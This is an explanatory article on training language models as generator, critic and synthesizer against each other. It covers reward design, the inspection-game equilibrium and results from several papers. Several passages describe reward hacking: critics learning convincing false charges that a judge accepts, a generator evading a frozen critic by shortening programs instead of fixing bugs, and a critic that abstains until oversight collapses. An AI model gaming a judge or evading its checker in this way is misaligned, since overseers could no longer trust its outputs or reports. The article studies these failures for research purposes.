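# Training a generator, a critic and a synthesizer against each other, and how the critic goes wrong

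## The three roles and one round of training

Generator-critic training is a family of methods for improving large language models (programs that learn from text and answer a prompt by writing a continuation). The fullest version has three roles. A generator writes an answer, a critic looks for faults in it, and a synthesizer reads the answer and the critique and writes the final version. One model can fill several roles under different prompts, and the synthesizer is often the generator prompted again.

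One reason to build such systems is that revision might make answers better. Another is to reduce the amount of checking during training. A program can fail on endlessly many inputs, and an eight-sentence biography contains thirty-odd separate claims, so checking everything in every draft takes a great deal of work or is impossible. *RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, checks only the one fault that the critic points to, which takes little work. A third reason comes from AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two models argue in front of a judge weaker than either, in the hope that the argument would expose errors the judge could not find alone. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model in this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

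### One round, on a program of three lines

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers. The generator sees the task and nothing else. It writes:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The function has one bug. For lists of even length, it returns the upper of the two middle values instead of their mean, so [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 3 instead of 2.5. It is correct for lists of odd length.

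The critic sees the task and the program, but not a reference solution or any private reasoning the generator did before answering. It makes two charges, each alleging one specific fault. It rightly says that the function mishandles lists of even length, such as [1, 2, 3, 4]. It also says, wrongly, that the index runs one place too far on lists of odd length, so that [3, 1, 2] gives 3. The sorted list is [1, 2, 3] and the index is 1, so the function correctly returns 2.

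The synthesizer sees the task, the program and both charges, with neither charge labeled as real or imaginary. If it works through the two examples, it adds a branch for even lengths and leaves the rest alone, which makes the program correct. If it accepts both charges, it also moves the odd-length index down by one. The program then handles even-length lists correctly but fails on odd-length ones, returning 1 for [3, 1, 2].

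The next step is to score the round, which is easiest when a trusted solution to the same task is available. A script runs the trusted solution and the generator's program on each input the critic named, and compares the outputs. The outputs differ on [1, 2, 3, 4], which confirms the critic's claim about even-length lists, but they match on [3, 1, 2], so the claim about odd-length lists is rejected. The critic earns 1 for the confirmed claim and 0 for the rejected one, and the generator earns the reverse. If the synthesizer is also being trained, it earns 1 when its revision passes the tests.

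The last step changes the weights, the numbers inside a network that determine what it writes. Reinforcement learning samples many outputs from a model, scores each one with a reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Any behaviour that tends to earn the reward becomes more common, including behaviour that the reward's designers didn't intend. Many methods also penalize drifting too far from the starting model, to keep training stable.

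In its coding experiments, *RLAC* samples two charges per program and updates the critic on pairs, raising the probability of a charge that held up relative to one that did not. The median round would supply one such pair. *RLAC* updates the generator the same way across eight programs for the same task, raising the probability of programs that survived their charge relative to those that did not. A program's score depends on which fault the critic names. If the critic had alleged only the odd-length fault, the buggy program would have received full marks, so training with a poor critic rewards the generator for buggy programs.

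### Which roles learn

Real systems usually omit part of this setup. *RLAC* has no synthesizer; it trains the generator and the critic, and the critic's charge goes only to the script that checks it. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) also train two roles in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. Their solver writes Python code or abstains. Their auditor sees the problem and the code, and either writes a single assertion (a line that fails if a stated condition is false) or abstains. Updating both models at every step would take a lot of computation, so the two take turns. The solver learns while the auditor is frozen (its weights do not change), and then the auditor learns against the new solver. The researchers point out that the failed assertion could go back to the solver for a repair, but their main experiments stop after one pass.

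Other groups train only the critic. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) freeze the generator and use it to write the revision after the critique. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) also updates only the critic and lists this as a limitation, since a generator may need training to make good use of criticism. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm, instead alternates between training the critic and training a single agent that both drafts and revises.

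Kenton and colleagues train a single network to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. Each role supplies roughly half of every training batch. Each player first reasons in private, and the opponent and the judge receive only the answer that follows. The judge's weights stay frozen throughout training.

*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to training all three roles. It starts from three copies of one base model and trains them separately as generator, verifier and refinement model. But the training is cooperative, since all three are credited according to whether the final answer is correct, and no role gains from another's loss. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) updates three roles simultaneously on one shared model, but its roles are a proposer of questions, a solver and a judge.

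Few published systems train a generator, a critic and a synthesizer against each other at the same time. Most of the evidence comes from pairs, either a generator against a critic or a critic with a frozen model that revises. We mostly have to infer how the errors found in pairs combine when all three roles are learning.

The names for the roles are inconsistent, partly because the ideas come from different traditions. "Prover" and "verifier" are terms from prover-verifier games, the setting of *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). *MarsRL* (2025) and *SRPO* (2026) both describe a solver and a verifier but use different names for the third role. The word "synthesizer" appears in *Are Language Models Up to Sequential Optimization Problems?* (2025), whose method uses prompting.

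| Work | Generator | Critic | Synthesizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Alice | Bob | none |
| Agarwal and colleagues | solver | auditor | none in the main experiments |
| Xi and colleagues | actor | critic | the actor, prompted again |
| Motwani and colleagues | generator | verifier | refinement model |
| *MarsRL* | solver | verifier | corrector |
| *SRPO* | solver | verifier | aggregator |
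| *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* | prover (a solver plus translators) | verifier | none |
| *Are Language Models Up to Sequential Optimization Problems?* | actor | critic | synthesizer (the previous round's actor) |

A "verifier" in this table is a language model giving an opinion, and it can be wrong in all the ways a critic can.

### Where the critic's reward comes from

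The script in the median example is a validator, a check that doesn't rely on a model's opinion, such as running a test, consulting a reference text or comparing with a known answer. A judge is a model or a person that reads the answer and the criticism and decides which is right, and it can be mistaken. A critic can get four kinds of reward, based on a validator's result, a judge's decision, the quality of the revision, or a comparison with labelled verdicts. The same critique of the same three lines of code can receive quite different rewards under each.

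With a validator, the critic is rewarded for each charge separately, so it gets a reward for the even-length charge but not for the odd-length one. For biographies, the validator in *RLAC* first confirms that the disputed claim occurs in the sentence the critic points to, then looks the claim up in Wikipedia. Without the first step, a critic could invent a false claim and then refute it. A validator can also be wrong. The trusted solutions in the coding experiments came from another language model and were filtered with the dataset's own tests, and *RLAC* acknowledges that some of those tests are faulty.

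Basing the critic's reward on a judge's verdict rewards charges that the judge accepts. Kenton and colleagues sample their judge eight times on each exchange. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and him 0.25. The judge rules on whether Alice's final answer is correct and does not score Bob's charges individually. In the round with the median program, the program is wrong, so a verdict against it would be right even if the imaginary odd-length fault swayed the judge. If the program had been correct, the same imaginary charge might still have won votes from a judge that could not trace an index.

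Paying for the quality of the revision makes the critic's income depend on what the synthesizer does next. If the synthesizer ignores the odd-length charge, the revised program passes and the whole critique earns full reward. If it obeys, the program fails and the same words earn nothing. Motwani and colleagues smooth out some of this luck. They sample several revisions for every critique and set the critique's value to the fraction of them that are correct:

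V(critique) ≈ (number of correct revisions) / (number of revisions)

A critique counts as good if its value is above one half. If two of three revisions of the median function are correct, the critique's value is 2/3, and it is added to the good examples even though the fault it describes is imaginary. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* also avoids assessing the critique directly, and instead rewards it when the revised answer is preferred to the original.

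The remaining source is a label, known in advance, that records whether the answer is right. The critic gives its verdict, and the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. Xi and colleagues use this reward in the first of their two training stages, before they bring in the revision. The verifier in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* also learns from correctness labels, but it is trained to predict them by ordinary supervised learning rather than through a reward. In the median round, the verdict "this program is wrong" matches the label, so the critic gets the full reward, and its odd-length claim does not reduce it.

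The source of the reward largely determines how the critic fails, because each source leaves part of the critique unscored and training doesn't constrain that part. A reward based on labels doesn't score the reasons behind the verdict. A reward from a judge doesn't separate sound charges from merely convincing ones. A reward for the revision doesn't score individual charges. A validator scores only the charges the critic makes, so a bug the critic never mentions doesn't affect the reward.

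### Errors in opposite directions

A false positive is a charge against something that is correct, like the odd-length charge. A missed fault is a real fault that the critic does not report. These errors can be counted by answer or by charge. Agarwal and colleagues count by answer, so flagging a correct program is a false positive and passing a wrong one is a "silent failure". Counted this way, the median round is a correct catch with no errors, but it contains a false positive when counted by charge. Error rates from papers that count differently are not directly comparable.

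Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the task the reward stands for. A generator can do this by learning to write convincing wrong answers, and a critic by learning to make convincing false charges. Kenton and colleagues detect it by tracking how well the judge's verdicts agree with the true answers, which they know but keep out of the training. If agreement falls as training goes on, the generator or the critic is hacking the judge.

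An adversarially tuned critic is one whose reward rises when the generator's falls. The term describes only how the critic is rewarded, so such a critic may still be perfectly honest if a reliable validator ensures that only real faults are rewarded. Without reliable checking, training pushes it towards false positives. A sycophantic critic approves, or softens its criticism, because training rewarded approval or because it shares the generator's leanings. It typically misses real faults. In the median function example, a critic that has gone wrong in the adversarial way adds the false charge about odd-length lists, while a sycophantic critic leaves out the real one about even-length lists.

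A critic that invents faults can also overlook real ones. For example, a critic that reports the invented odd-length fault but misses the real one for even lengths makes both errors on the same three lines of code.

A critic can also go from conceding often to conceding rarely within a single training run, as Kenton and colleagues observed with Bob. Many of his early concessions to Alice were presumably deserved, since somewhat under two thirds of her answers were correct at the start. But that share rose to about three quarters, so an honest critic should have conceded more often as training went on. One of the prompts they tried told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but training on the reward outweighed that instruction.

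The drift can also go the other way. In the game that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, a solver that becomes more reliable gives its auditor fewer faults to catch, while each audit still carries a penalty and risks a false alarm. The auditor's best response is then to stop auditing, which gives the solver less reason to stay reliable. With fixed rewards, the pair generally has no stable point.

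## When it pays a critic to report a fault

Whether a critic gains by making a charge depends on how likely the fault is to be real and on what a false charge costs. Suppose a confirmed charge earns the critic a reward c, a false one costs it a penalty f, and every charge, true or false, costs it k, for instance to cover the computation of checking it. Silence earns nothing. If the fault is real with probability p, a charge earns on average

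p × c − (1 − p) × f − k

which is above zero exactly when

p > (f + k) / (c + f)

The right-hand side is the reporting threshold. With c = 1, f = 0.5 and k = 0.1, it is 0.6 / 1.5, or 0.4. On average, the critic then gains 0.15 by reporting a fault with a 50% chance of being real and loses 0.15 by reporting one with a 30% chance.

When f = k = 0, the threshold is zero, so even a far-fetched charge raises the critic's expected score, because it might be true and there is no penalty if it is false. The script that scored the median program worked this way, so the critic lost nothing by adding the imaginary fault. Allowing only one charge per answer helps somewhat, because a false charge then takes the place of a possible true one. But if the program is flawless, the critic still loses nothing by making a false charge.

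Researchers who test language models on factual questions use the same arithmetic to decide when a model should answer rather than admit it doesn't know. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests assistants that answer from a collection of documents, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and an abstention earns 0. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining only above 80% confidence, which is also what the formula gives for c = 1, f = 4 and k = 0. With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing is always the better choice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends stating the threshold in the instructions, so that a single model can adapt to different stakes. A critic's prompt could also state the threshold. Otherwise the critic has to learn the size of the penalty from its rewards.

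The right penalties don't help much if the critic's probabilities are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rule of this type and notes that it gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its own chance of being right. A critic that is 50% confident in faults that are real only 20% of the time will keep making charges that lose it reward until training corrects the habit. The threshold matters even if the critic doesn't calculate anything. Agarwal and colleagues call a behaviour "incentivized" only if the training signal makes it more probable. In that sense, the threshold separates the kinds of charge that training encourages from the kinds it discourages.

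So far, the critic has earned c for a charge only if the fault is real. When a judge decides, the critic earns c if the judge accepts the charge, and p becomes the probability of acceptance. Making a charge it knows is false then raises the critic's expected reward whenever the judge would accept the charge with probability above (f + k) / (c + f), the same threshold as before. This extension is arithmetic and does not come from a paper, although a formula for fallible judges in the appendix by Agarwal and colleagues gives the same threshold when every answer is sound.

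Suppose the judge accepts 90% of real charges and 45% of invented ones. With the penalty f at 0.5, the threshold is 0.4 and an invented charge earns 0.075 on average. Raising f to 1 lifts the threshold to 0.55, and an invented charge then loses 0.2 on average while a real one still earns 0.7. So a penalty can deter false charges as long as the judge accepts them less often than real ones. But the 45% is an average, and training favours the invented charges that this particular judge accepts most often. Critics have learned to exploit judges in this way. If the judge accepts those charges 80% of the time, a penalty of 1 is far too small to deter them.

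### The same critic with a better generator

The reliability of a critic's fault reports also depends on the share of answers that are faulty. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones, and it reviews 1,000 answers from a weak generator and 1,000 from a strong one.

| | Weak generator (40% faulty) | Strong generator (5% faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers flagged | 320 of 400 | 40 of 50 |
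| Sound answers flagged | 60 of 600 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 30% |

The critic behaves identically in both columns, but a much smaller share of its flags are correct in the second because there are many more sound answers to flag by mistake. Anyone who tracked only that share over a training run would conclude that the critic was getting worse, when the generator was actually improving. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the 80% and the 10% separately.

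The critic's reward changes too. With c = 1, f = 0.5 and k = 0.1, the critic gains an average of 0.66 per flag against the weak generator and loses an average of 0.16 per flag against the strong one. It breaks even when about 8% of answers are faulty. Below that, a critic that can't tell its strong suspicions from its weak ones gets more reward by never flagging, even though it would then miss the 40 faulty answers it now catches. If it can tell them apart, it should report only the strong ones.

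Something similar happens with human bug-hunters. Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* wrote that curl, the widely used data-transfer program whose development he leads, had received seven security reports that week, one of which proved accurate. He still described the quality of incoming reports as high, explaining that many concern ordinary bugs or unclear documentation instead of security holes. One week is a tiny sample, but it shows that a low share of confirmed reports needn't mean careless reporters.

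### The solver-auditor game

In the table, the generator's error rate was taken as given. In training, it depends partly on the critic, because a generator that loses reward whenever the critic catches an error will make fewer errors. Agarwal and colleagues analyse the generator and critic together in their solver-auditor game. The game isn't zero-sum, unlike a min-max objective, in which one player maximizes exactly what the other minimizes.

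In the basic version, the critic chooses how often to audit, and an audit always reveals whether the answer is sound. An audit earns c if the answer is wrong, costs f if it is sound, and costs k either way. If s is the probability that an answer is sound, the average gain from an audit is

audit margin = c − k − s × (c + f)

This is positive when the generator's error rate, 1 − s, is above the reporting threshold, (f + k) / (c + f).

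The generator has a reason to give wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues assume that it gets some extra benefit Ω from them, because ordinary training on human approval favours a plausible wrong answer over an admission of ignorance. If an audit catches the wrong answer, the generator loses D, the difference between its reward for a sound answer and its reward for a wrong one that the critic catches. With a as the probability of an audit, the average gain from being sound is

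deterrence margin = a × D − Ω

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The game has no equilibrium in which each player always makes the same choice if Ω is positive but smaller than D, catching an error earns the critic more reward than the audit takes away, and auditing a sound answer loses reward. If the generator is always sound, the critic stops auditing. The generator then starts giving wrong answers, which makes auditing worthwhile again.

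The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both players vary their behaviour so that both margins are zero:

error rate = (f + k) / (c + f)

audit rate = Ω / D

The generator's penalty affects only the critic's audit rate, and the critic's payments affect only the generator's error rate. With c = 1, f = 0.5 and k = 0.1 as before, and with Ω = 0.5 and D = 1, the generator is wrong 40% of the time and the critic audits half the answers, so 20% of all answers are wrong and unaudited. Doubling the generator's penalty to D = 2 lowers the audit rate to 25% but leaves the error rate at 40%, so the share of answers that are wrong and unaudited rises to 30%. In this model, reducing the error rate requires changing the critic's payments. For example, doubling c lowers the error rate to 24%.

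Social scientists knew this result long before anyone applied it to language models. It comes from the inspection game, which *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) used to model criminals and the police. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) describes the same effect, in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) tested the theory in an experiment. Agarwal and colleagues summarize that and later laboratory work as showing that higher punishment reduces inspection, as the theory predicts, but that offenders respond to penalties more than it predicts. They take this as a reason to measure what trained models do instead of trusting the formula.

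Training may also never reach the equilibrium. If the error rate drifts slightly above its equilibrium value, the critic audits more, which pushes the error rate below that value, and the critic then audits less. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, study this process in populations of citizens and inspectors who imitate whoever earned more. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection circle the equilibrium without settling there. In finite ones, small random changes eventually end the cycle by leaving each population with a single behaviour, and severe penalties then do make crime more likely to die out. These results don't carry over directly to two neural networks, which are not a population of imitators.

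A judge that makes mistakes can lead the generator and critic to a stable but undesirable state. In the appendix by Agarwal and colleagues, the critic is rewarded for an audit whenever the judge condemns the answer, rightly or wrongly. If the judge condemns 45% of sound answers and the threshold for auditing is 0.4, the critic gains on average by auditing even when every answer is sound. With a large enough penalty on the generator, the two can settle into a pattern where the generator is always sound and the critic always audits. The researchers object that constant auditing takes a lot of resources. The judge would also condemn nearly half of the answers, even though all of them are sound.

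### Adjusting the rewards during training

Since fixed rewards give no stable point at which the generator is reliable and audits are rare, Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards during training. They first assign each outcome a value, separate from the models' rewards. A correct program that the critic leaves alone is worth 1, a wrong one that it catches 0.5, an abstention by the generator 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an uncaught wrong program −1. A controller then chooses among eight reward tables. One table encourages auditing, with a reward of 1.7 for a catch and a penalty of 0.55 for a false alarm. Another discourages false alarms, with a reward of 0.75 and a penalty of 1.7. By the threshold formula, ignoring the smaller amounts assigned to silence and missed bugs, reporting a fault raises the critic's expected reward when its confidence is above about 24% under the first table and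 about 69% under the second.

The controller uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options of uncertain value. After each round of training, it uses held-out problems to measure how well the current table worked. It then draws a random score for every table and uses the table with the highest score in the next round. The scores are centred on each table's recent average and spread more widely for tables it has rarely tried. The controller therefore favours tables that have done well but still tests others.

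Both roles started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, and trained for 80 rounds on about 3,600 programming problems. There were three main baselines. The first trained only the generator, for the same total number of training steps. The second trained both roles with a fixed binary reward, where each role earns either 0 or 1. The third kept the controller's default table throughout.

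Adjusting the rewards cut the hallucination rate, which the researchers define as the share of all samples that are wrong programs, from 61.9% to 28.6% on 200 held-out problems. That is 52% lower than the best of the three baselines, which finished between 59.8% and 62.2%. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems, the rate was 32% lower than under the fixed binary reward (57% compared with 84%).

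The generator achieved much of this by abstaining. That could have been a trivial success, since a generator the researchers trained alone, with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, abstained on 97.5% of the held-out problems and solved 1.5% of them. To test whether the generator trained with adjusted rewards chose its abstentions better, they blocked it from abstaining. On the held-out problems where it would have abstained, 86% of its forced answers were wrong, against 58% across all problems, so it was mostly declining problems it would have got wrong. But on LiveCodeBench it abstained so much that it solved fewer problems overall than the fixed-binary generator, and it scored below the untrained model on the researchers' own table of values.

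Oversight collapsed in the run with the default table, where the critic was abstaining 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues say this happened because correct programs had become common enough to make auditing unrewarding. That can't be the full explanation, because about 60% of this generator's held-out samples were still wrong programs at the end of training. The default table also penalizes the critic by 0.15 for an assertion that misses a bug, 1 for one that wrongly fails a correct program, and 2 for an invalid line. A critic that is bad at writing assertions may therefore do better to abstain, even when it rightly suspects a program is wrong.

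The simple game predicts that the critic should start auditing again once catching errors would increase its reward, but this critic didn't. The training method probably contributed. It compares eight of the critic's outputs on the same program and reinforces those that earned more than the others. If 99.7% of outputs are abstentions, spread evenly across programs, all eight will be abstentions about 98% of the time. They then earn the same reward, so there is nothing to reinforce.

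It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from adjusting the rewards. The generator trained alone and the one trained with the fixed binary reward received 0 both for abstaining and for submitting a wrong program, so their rewards gave no advantage to abstaining. The default table gives 0.1 for abstaining, but it gives the same for an uncaught wrong program, so that advantage disappeared when the critic stopped reporting faults. Some of the controller's other tables penalize uncaught errors, but none of the baselines kept one of those tables fixed. The controller also used all eight tables about equally often, between 8 and 11 times each, and its final estimates of their value differed by less than 0.02. Perhaps variety helped more than good choices did. A baseline that switched tables at random would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers don't include one.

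The researchers ran each main variant only once and describe the experiments as an initial testbed. Coding is also an unusually favourable case, because tests can check whether a program works. Another check suggests that the generator accounts for most of the gain. When the researchers paired generators and critics from different points in the run, later generators kept improving the results, while critics were on average most useful at round 22 of 80. Revising samples in response to the critic's assertions fixed 10 and broke 13 under adjusted rewards, but fixed 15 and broke 4 under the fixed binary reward.

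Agarwal and colleagues also propose, but don't test, a way to make silence risky for the critic. A judge would review every flagged answer and a random sample of the unflagged ones, and the critic would be penalized for each miss the judge found. If the judge is reliable, reviews a fraction r of unflagged answers and imposes a penalty m for each miss, the reporting threshold falls to (f + k) / (c + f + r × m). With the earlier values, reviewing one in ten unflagged answers and setting the penalty at 5 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3. The critic can no longer hide errors by never flagging anything, but the reviews don't guarantee that the generator will be deterred. If the critic flagged sound answers more often than wrong ones, it could even make sound answers the worse choice for the generator.

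### Several critics

Another option is for several critics to look at each answer, with the judge or test called in once a set number of them object. Agarwal and colleagues discuss this only briefly and ran no experiments on it. More critics may catch more faults, but each can also leave the checking to the others. Critics may send answers for review unnecessarily, and if they influence one another, a single false alarm can lead to many more. The researchers suggest rewarding complaints that add information useful for reaching a correct verdict, but admit that deciding which complaints are informative may be the harder problem.

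The earlier figures show how much depends on the critics' independence. Suppose three critics each flag 80% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones, and 5% of answers are faulty. If their errors are independent and one objection is enough to flag an answer, they catch 99% of the faulty answers, but only 16% of the flagged answers are faulty. Requiring two objections lowers the catch rate to 90% and raises the share of flagged answers that are faulty to 63%. If the three critics are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, requiring two objections makes no difference, and 30% of flagged answers are faulty, the same as with a single critic.

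## Critics whose charges are checked by a test or a known answer

When a validator checks every charge, the generator and critic can play a min-max game, in which the generator tries to raise a score that the critic tries to lower. Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, made this idea widespread in machine learning. One network makes images, another tries to tell them apart from real ones, and each improves by training against the other.

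### From every requirement to the worst one

*RLAC* adapts the min-max game to text. It starts from a strict standard, under which an answer counts as correct only if it meets every requirement of its task. Let R(c) be 1 if the answer meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying R(c) over all requirements gives the strict standard, because one zero makes the whole product zero. Taking the smallest R(c) gives the same result:

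R(c₁) × R(c₂) × … × R(cₙ) = min over c of R(c)

So anyone who could always find the worst requirement would need to check only that one. *RLAC* trains the critic to find it, which turns the objective into

max over generators, min over critics, of the average R(c)

where c is now whatever requirement the critic names.

The two objectives are equivalent only if the critic is perfect. Suppose a biography makes 30 claims and one is false. A critic that always finds the false claim gives the generator a score of 0, which is correct under the strict standard. A critic that picks a claim at random misses the false one 29 times out of 30, and each time the generator scores 1. As long as the validator is right, a weak critic can make an answer look better than it is but never worse.

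A perfect critic would at first give the generator almost nothing to learn from. The generator learns by comparing drafts that passed with drafts that failed, and a perfect critic would fail nearly every early draft. Before training, Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two models in the biography experiments, put about 12 false claims into each eight-sentence biography. An imperfect critic catches a draft with 12 errors more often than a draft with 3, so a draft's chance of passing depends on how many errors it has, not just on whether it has any. *RLAC* notes that demanding more charges per answer causes a related problem, because fewer answers pass them all and fewer pairs are left for training.

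### One charge and one check

For a biography, the critic writes a reason, a sentence number and, in at most eight words, the claim it says is false. The validator doesn't check the reason. For a program, the critic writes a single test input but not the output it expects. The trusted solution supplies the correct output, so the critic can't earn a reward by being wrong about it. An input counts only if the trusted solution produces a well-defined output for it. If the generator's program crashes on such an input, the charge succeeds.

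In one of the paper's examples, the task was to write a function that manages a grid of pixels and, when resizing it, fills the new area with empty pixels. The generator's function returned a blank grid of the new size, which erased the existing drawing. Before training, the critic proposed resizing an empty grid, where the function works. After training, it proposed enlarging a filled two-by-two grid to three by three, which exposes the bug.

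*RLAC* updates both models by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs like the one in the median example. For each pair of a better output a⁺ (a surviving answer or a confirmed charge) and a worse output a⁻, DPO minimizes

−log σ( β × [ log(π(a⁺) / π_ref(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻) / π_ref(a⁻)) ] )

π is the probability that the model gives an output, and π_ref is the probability under a reference copy of the model from before the update. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in π. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one.

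The critic's instructions ask for exactly one error or one failing test, even when the answer is flawless. The critic therefore decides only which charge to make, and the reporting threshold has no effect here.

### Results on biographies and code

The researchers trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others. Their main measure was FactScore, the share of a biography's claims that Wikipedia supports. *RLAC* raised FactScore from 0.653 to 0.889 with Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies. FactTune-FS, which checks every claim in every draft, reached 0.867.

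The larger difference was in the number of checks, about 77,000 for *RLAC* against 439,000 for FactTune-FS. Each *RLAC* training round used ten drafts per person and four charges per draft, so it needed 4,800 checks however long the biographies were. Checking every claim takes more work as the text grows, because an eight-sentence biography contains nearly twice as many claims as a four-sentence one. It can also count the same fact several times. If a sentence calls someone a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor, an automatic splitter may extract "is a singer", "is a Hong Kong singer" and "is a renowned Hong Kong singer" as separate claims.

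The evidence that *RLAC* needs fewer checks is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. With Qwen3-8B, it leads FactTune-FS by only 0.022, and the paper reports repeat runs only for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Over three runs with that model, *RLAC* averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS 0.793, with standard deviations of about 0.016. With Qwen3-8B, the biographies from FactTune-FS also contained slightly more correct claims (25.1 compared with 24.3). The count of checks also leaves out the computation for running and training a second 8-billion-parameter model as the critic. Still, the pattern was the same on descriptions of medical conditions, where *RLAC* reached 0.955 with about 77,000 checks and FactTune-FS reached 0.945 with about 524,000.

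In the main run, accuracy fell at first, with FactScore dropping from 0.653 to 0.641. The researchers attribute this to the critic, which at that stage often flagged minor errors or correct claims, so the generator learned little from its charges.

On code, *RLAC* raised the average of nine benchmark scores from 50.8 to 53.2 for the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 55.1 to 56.6 for the instruction-tuned version. AceCoder-Rule, which rewards programs for passing a fixed set of tests, reached 52.3 and 55.9. *RLAC* trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000 and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. The reduction in tests matters less than the reduction in checks on biographies, because running a test takes very little compute. The critic's advantage on code is that it can look for the inputs that a particular program gets wrong.

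### What happens when the critic stops learning

The researchers also trained generators against a frozen critic and against a validator that gave random rulings. They ran these comparisons on eight-sentence biographies, and the figures match the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Correct claims | False claims | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Random rulings | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
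| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Critic trained alongside the generator | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

Training against the frozen critic gives the highest FactScore, but only because the generator wrote less. Compared with the untrained model, that generator made about eight fewer false claims per biography, but also two fewer correct ones. The generator trained against a learning critic made about seven fewer false claims and two more correct ones. FactScore measures only the share of claims that are correct, so it doesn't reflect this difference. The min-max objective doesn't either, since every charge would fail against a biography too vague to contain a checkable error. Training both models produced more informative biographies in this experiment, but the reward doesn't guarantee this.

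The validator's rulings suggest how the generator got past the frozen critic. The share of the frozen critic's charges that were right quickly fell to about 19%. In the table, about 17.5% of the claims that remained were false, so if the two figures come from comparable runs, a critic choosing claims at random would do nearly as well. About 40% of the learning critic's charges were still right late in training.

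Even so, most of the learning critic's charges were false. This does little harm during training, because the validator rejects them. But if someone used this critic outside training and passed its charges directly to a synthesizer, most of those charges would be false, at least on answers from a generator that good.

On code, the researchers measured the share of the critic's tests that exposed a real bug. Over three rounds, this share fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with a frozen critic but stayed above 39% with a critic that kept learning. Better programs can also lower the share, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because the generator facing the frozen critic improved less. They also found that the frozen critic's tests had become slight variations of earlier ones, and that the generator avoided them by simplifying or shortening its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

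The effect on the programs themselves is less certain. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, the generator solved 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the learning one, a difference of two problems.

### How wrong can the validator be?

In the run with random rulings, the rulings appear to have wiped out the entire gain. *RLAC* goes further and concludes that noisy validation destabilizes training and leaves the generator worse than before, but the drop from 0.619 to 0.607 is no larger than the variation between the repeat runs.

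Yet the same paper describes the method as robust to noise on code, where some of the dataset's tests are faulty. The two findings are compatible because the amounts of noise are so different. If a validator reverses a fraction e of its rulings at random, the critic's average reward is 1 − e for a real charge and e for a false one, a gap of 1 − 2e. With 5% of rulings reversed, the gap is still 0.9, so learning slows but continues in the right direction. With random rulings, e is one half and the gap disappears. The trusted solutions in the coding experiments passed 99.7% of the dataset's tests, so the noise was probably near the low end, although faulty tests make that figure less reassuring. The experiments don't show how much noise the method can tolerate between those extremes.

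They also don't test errors that follow a pattern. Suppose the trusted solution for the median task had the same bug as the generator's program. The outputs would match on every list of even length, so the critic would lose each time it reported the real fault and would learn to stop reporting it. If the trusted solution instead failed on negative numbers, the critic would be rewarded for naming any list that exposed that failure, even when the generator's program was correct. *RLAC* argues that a critic that keeps adapting stays useful despite noise. But such a critic can also learn the validator's mistakes, most easily those that recur on the same kind of input.

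The researchers repeated the training with trusted solutions from GPT-4o instead of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the average score barely changed (56.5 compared with 56.6). So the gains probably don't depend on the quirks of one model's solutions. The paper's claim that scores improved on all benchmarks is slightly too strong. Eight of the nine scores rose for each version of the model, but the ninth stayed the same for the base version and fell from 20.3 to 19.6 for the other.

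### Prover-verifier games

Before *RLAC*, researchers had trained generators against critics in prover-verifier games, where the correct answers are known. The critic, called the verifier, learns from these known answers to judge whether the generator's answer is right, but it does not identify specific faults.

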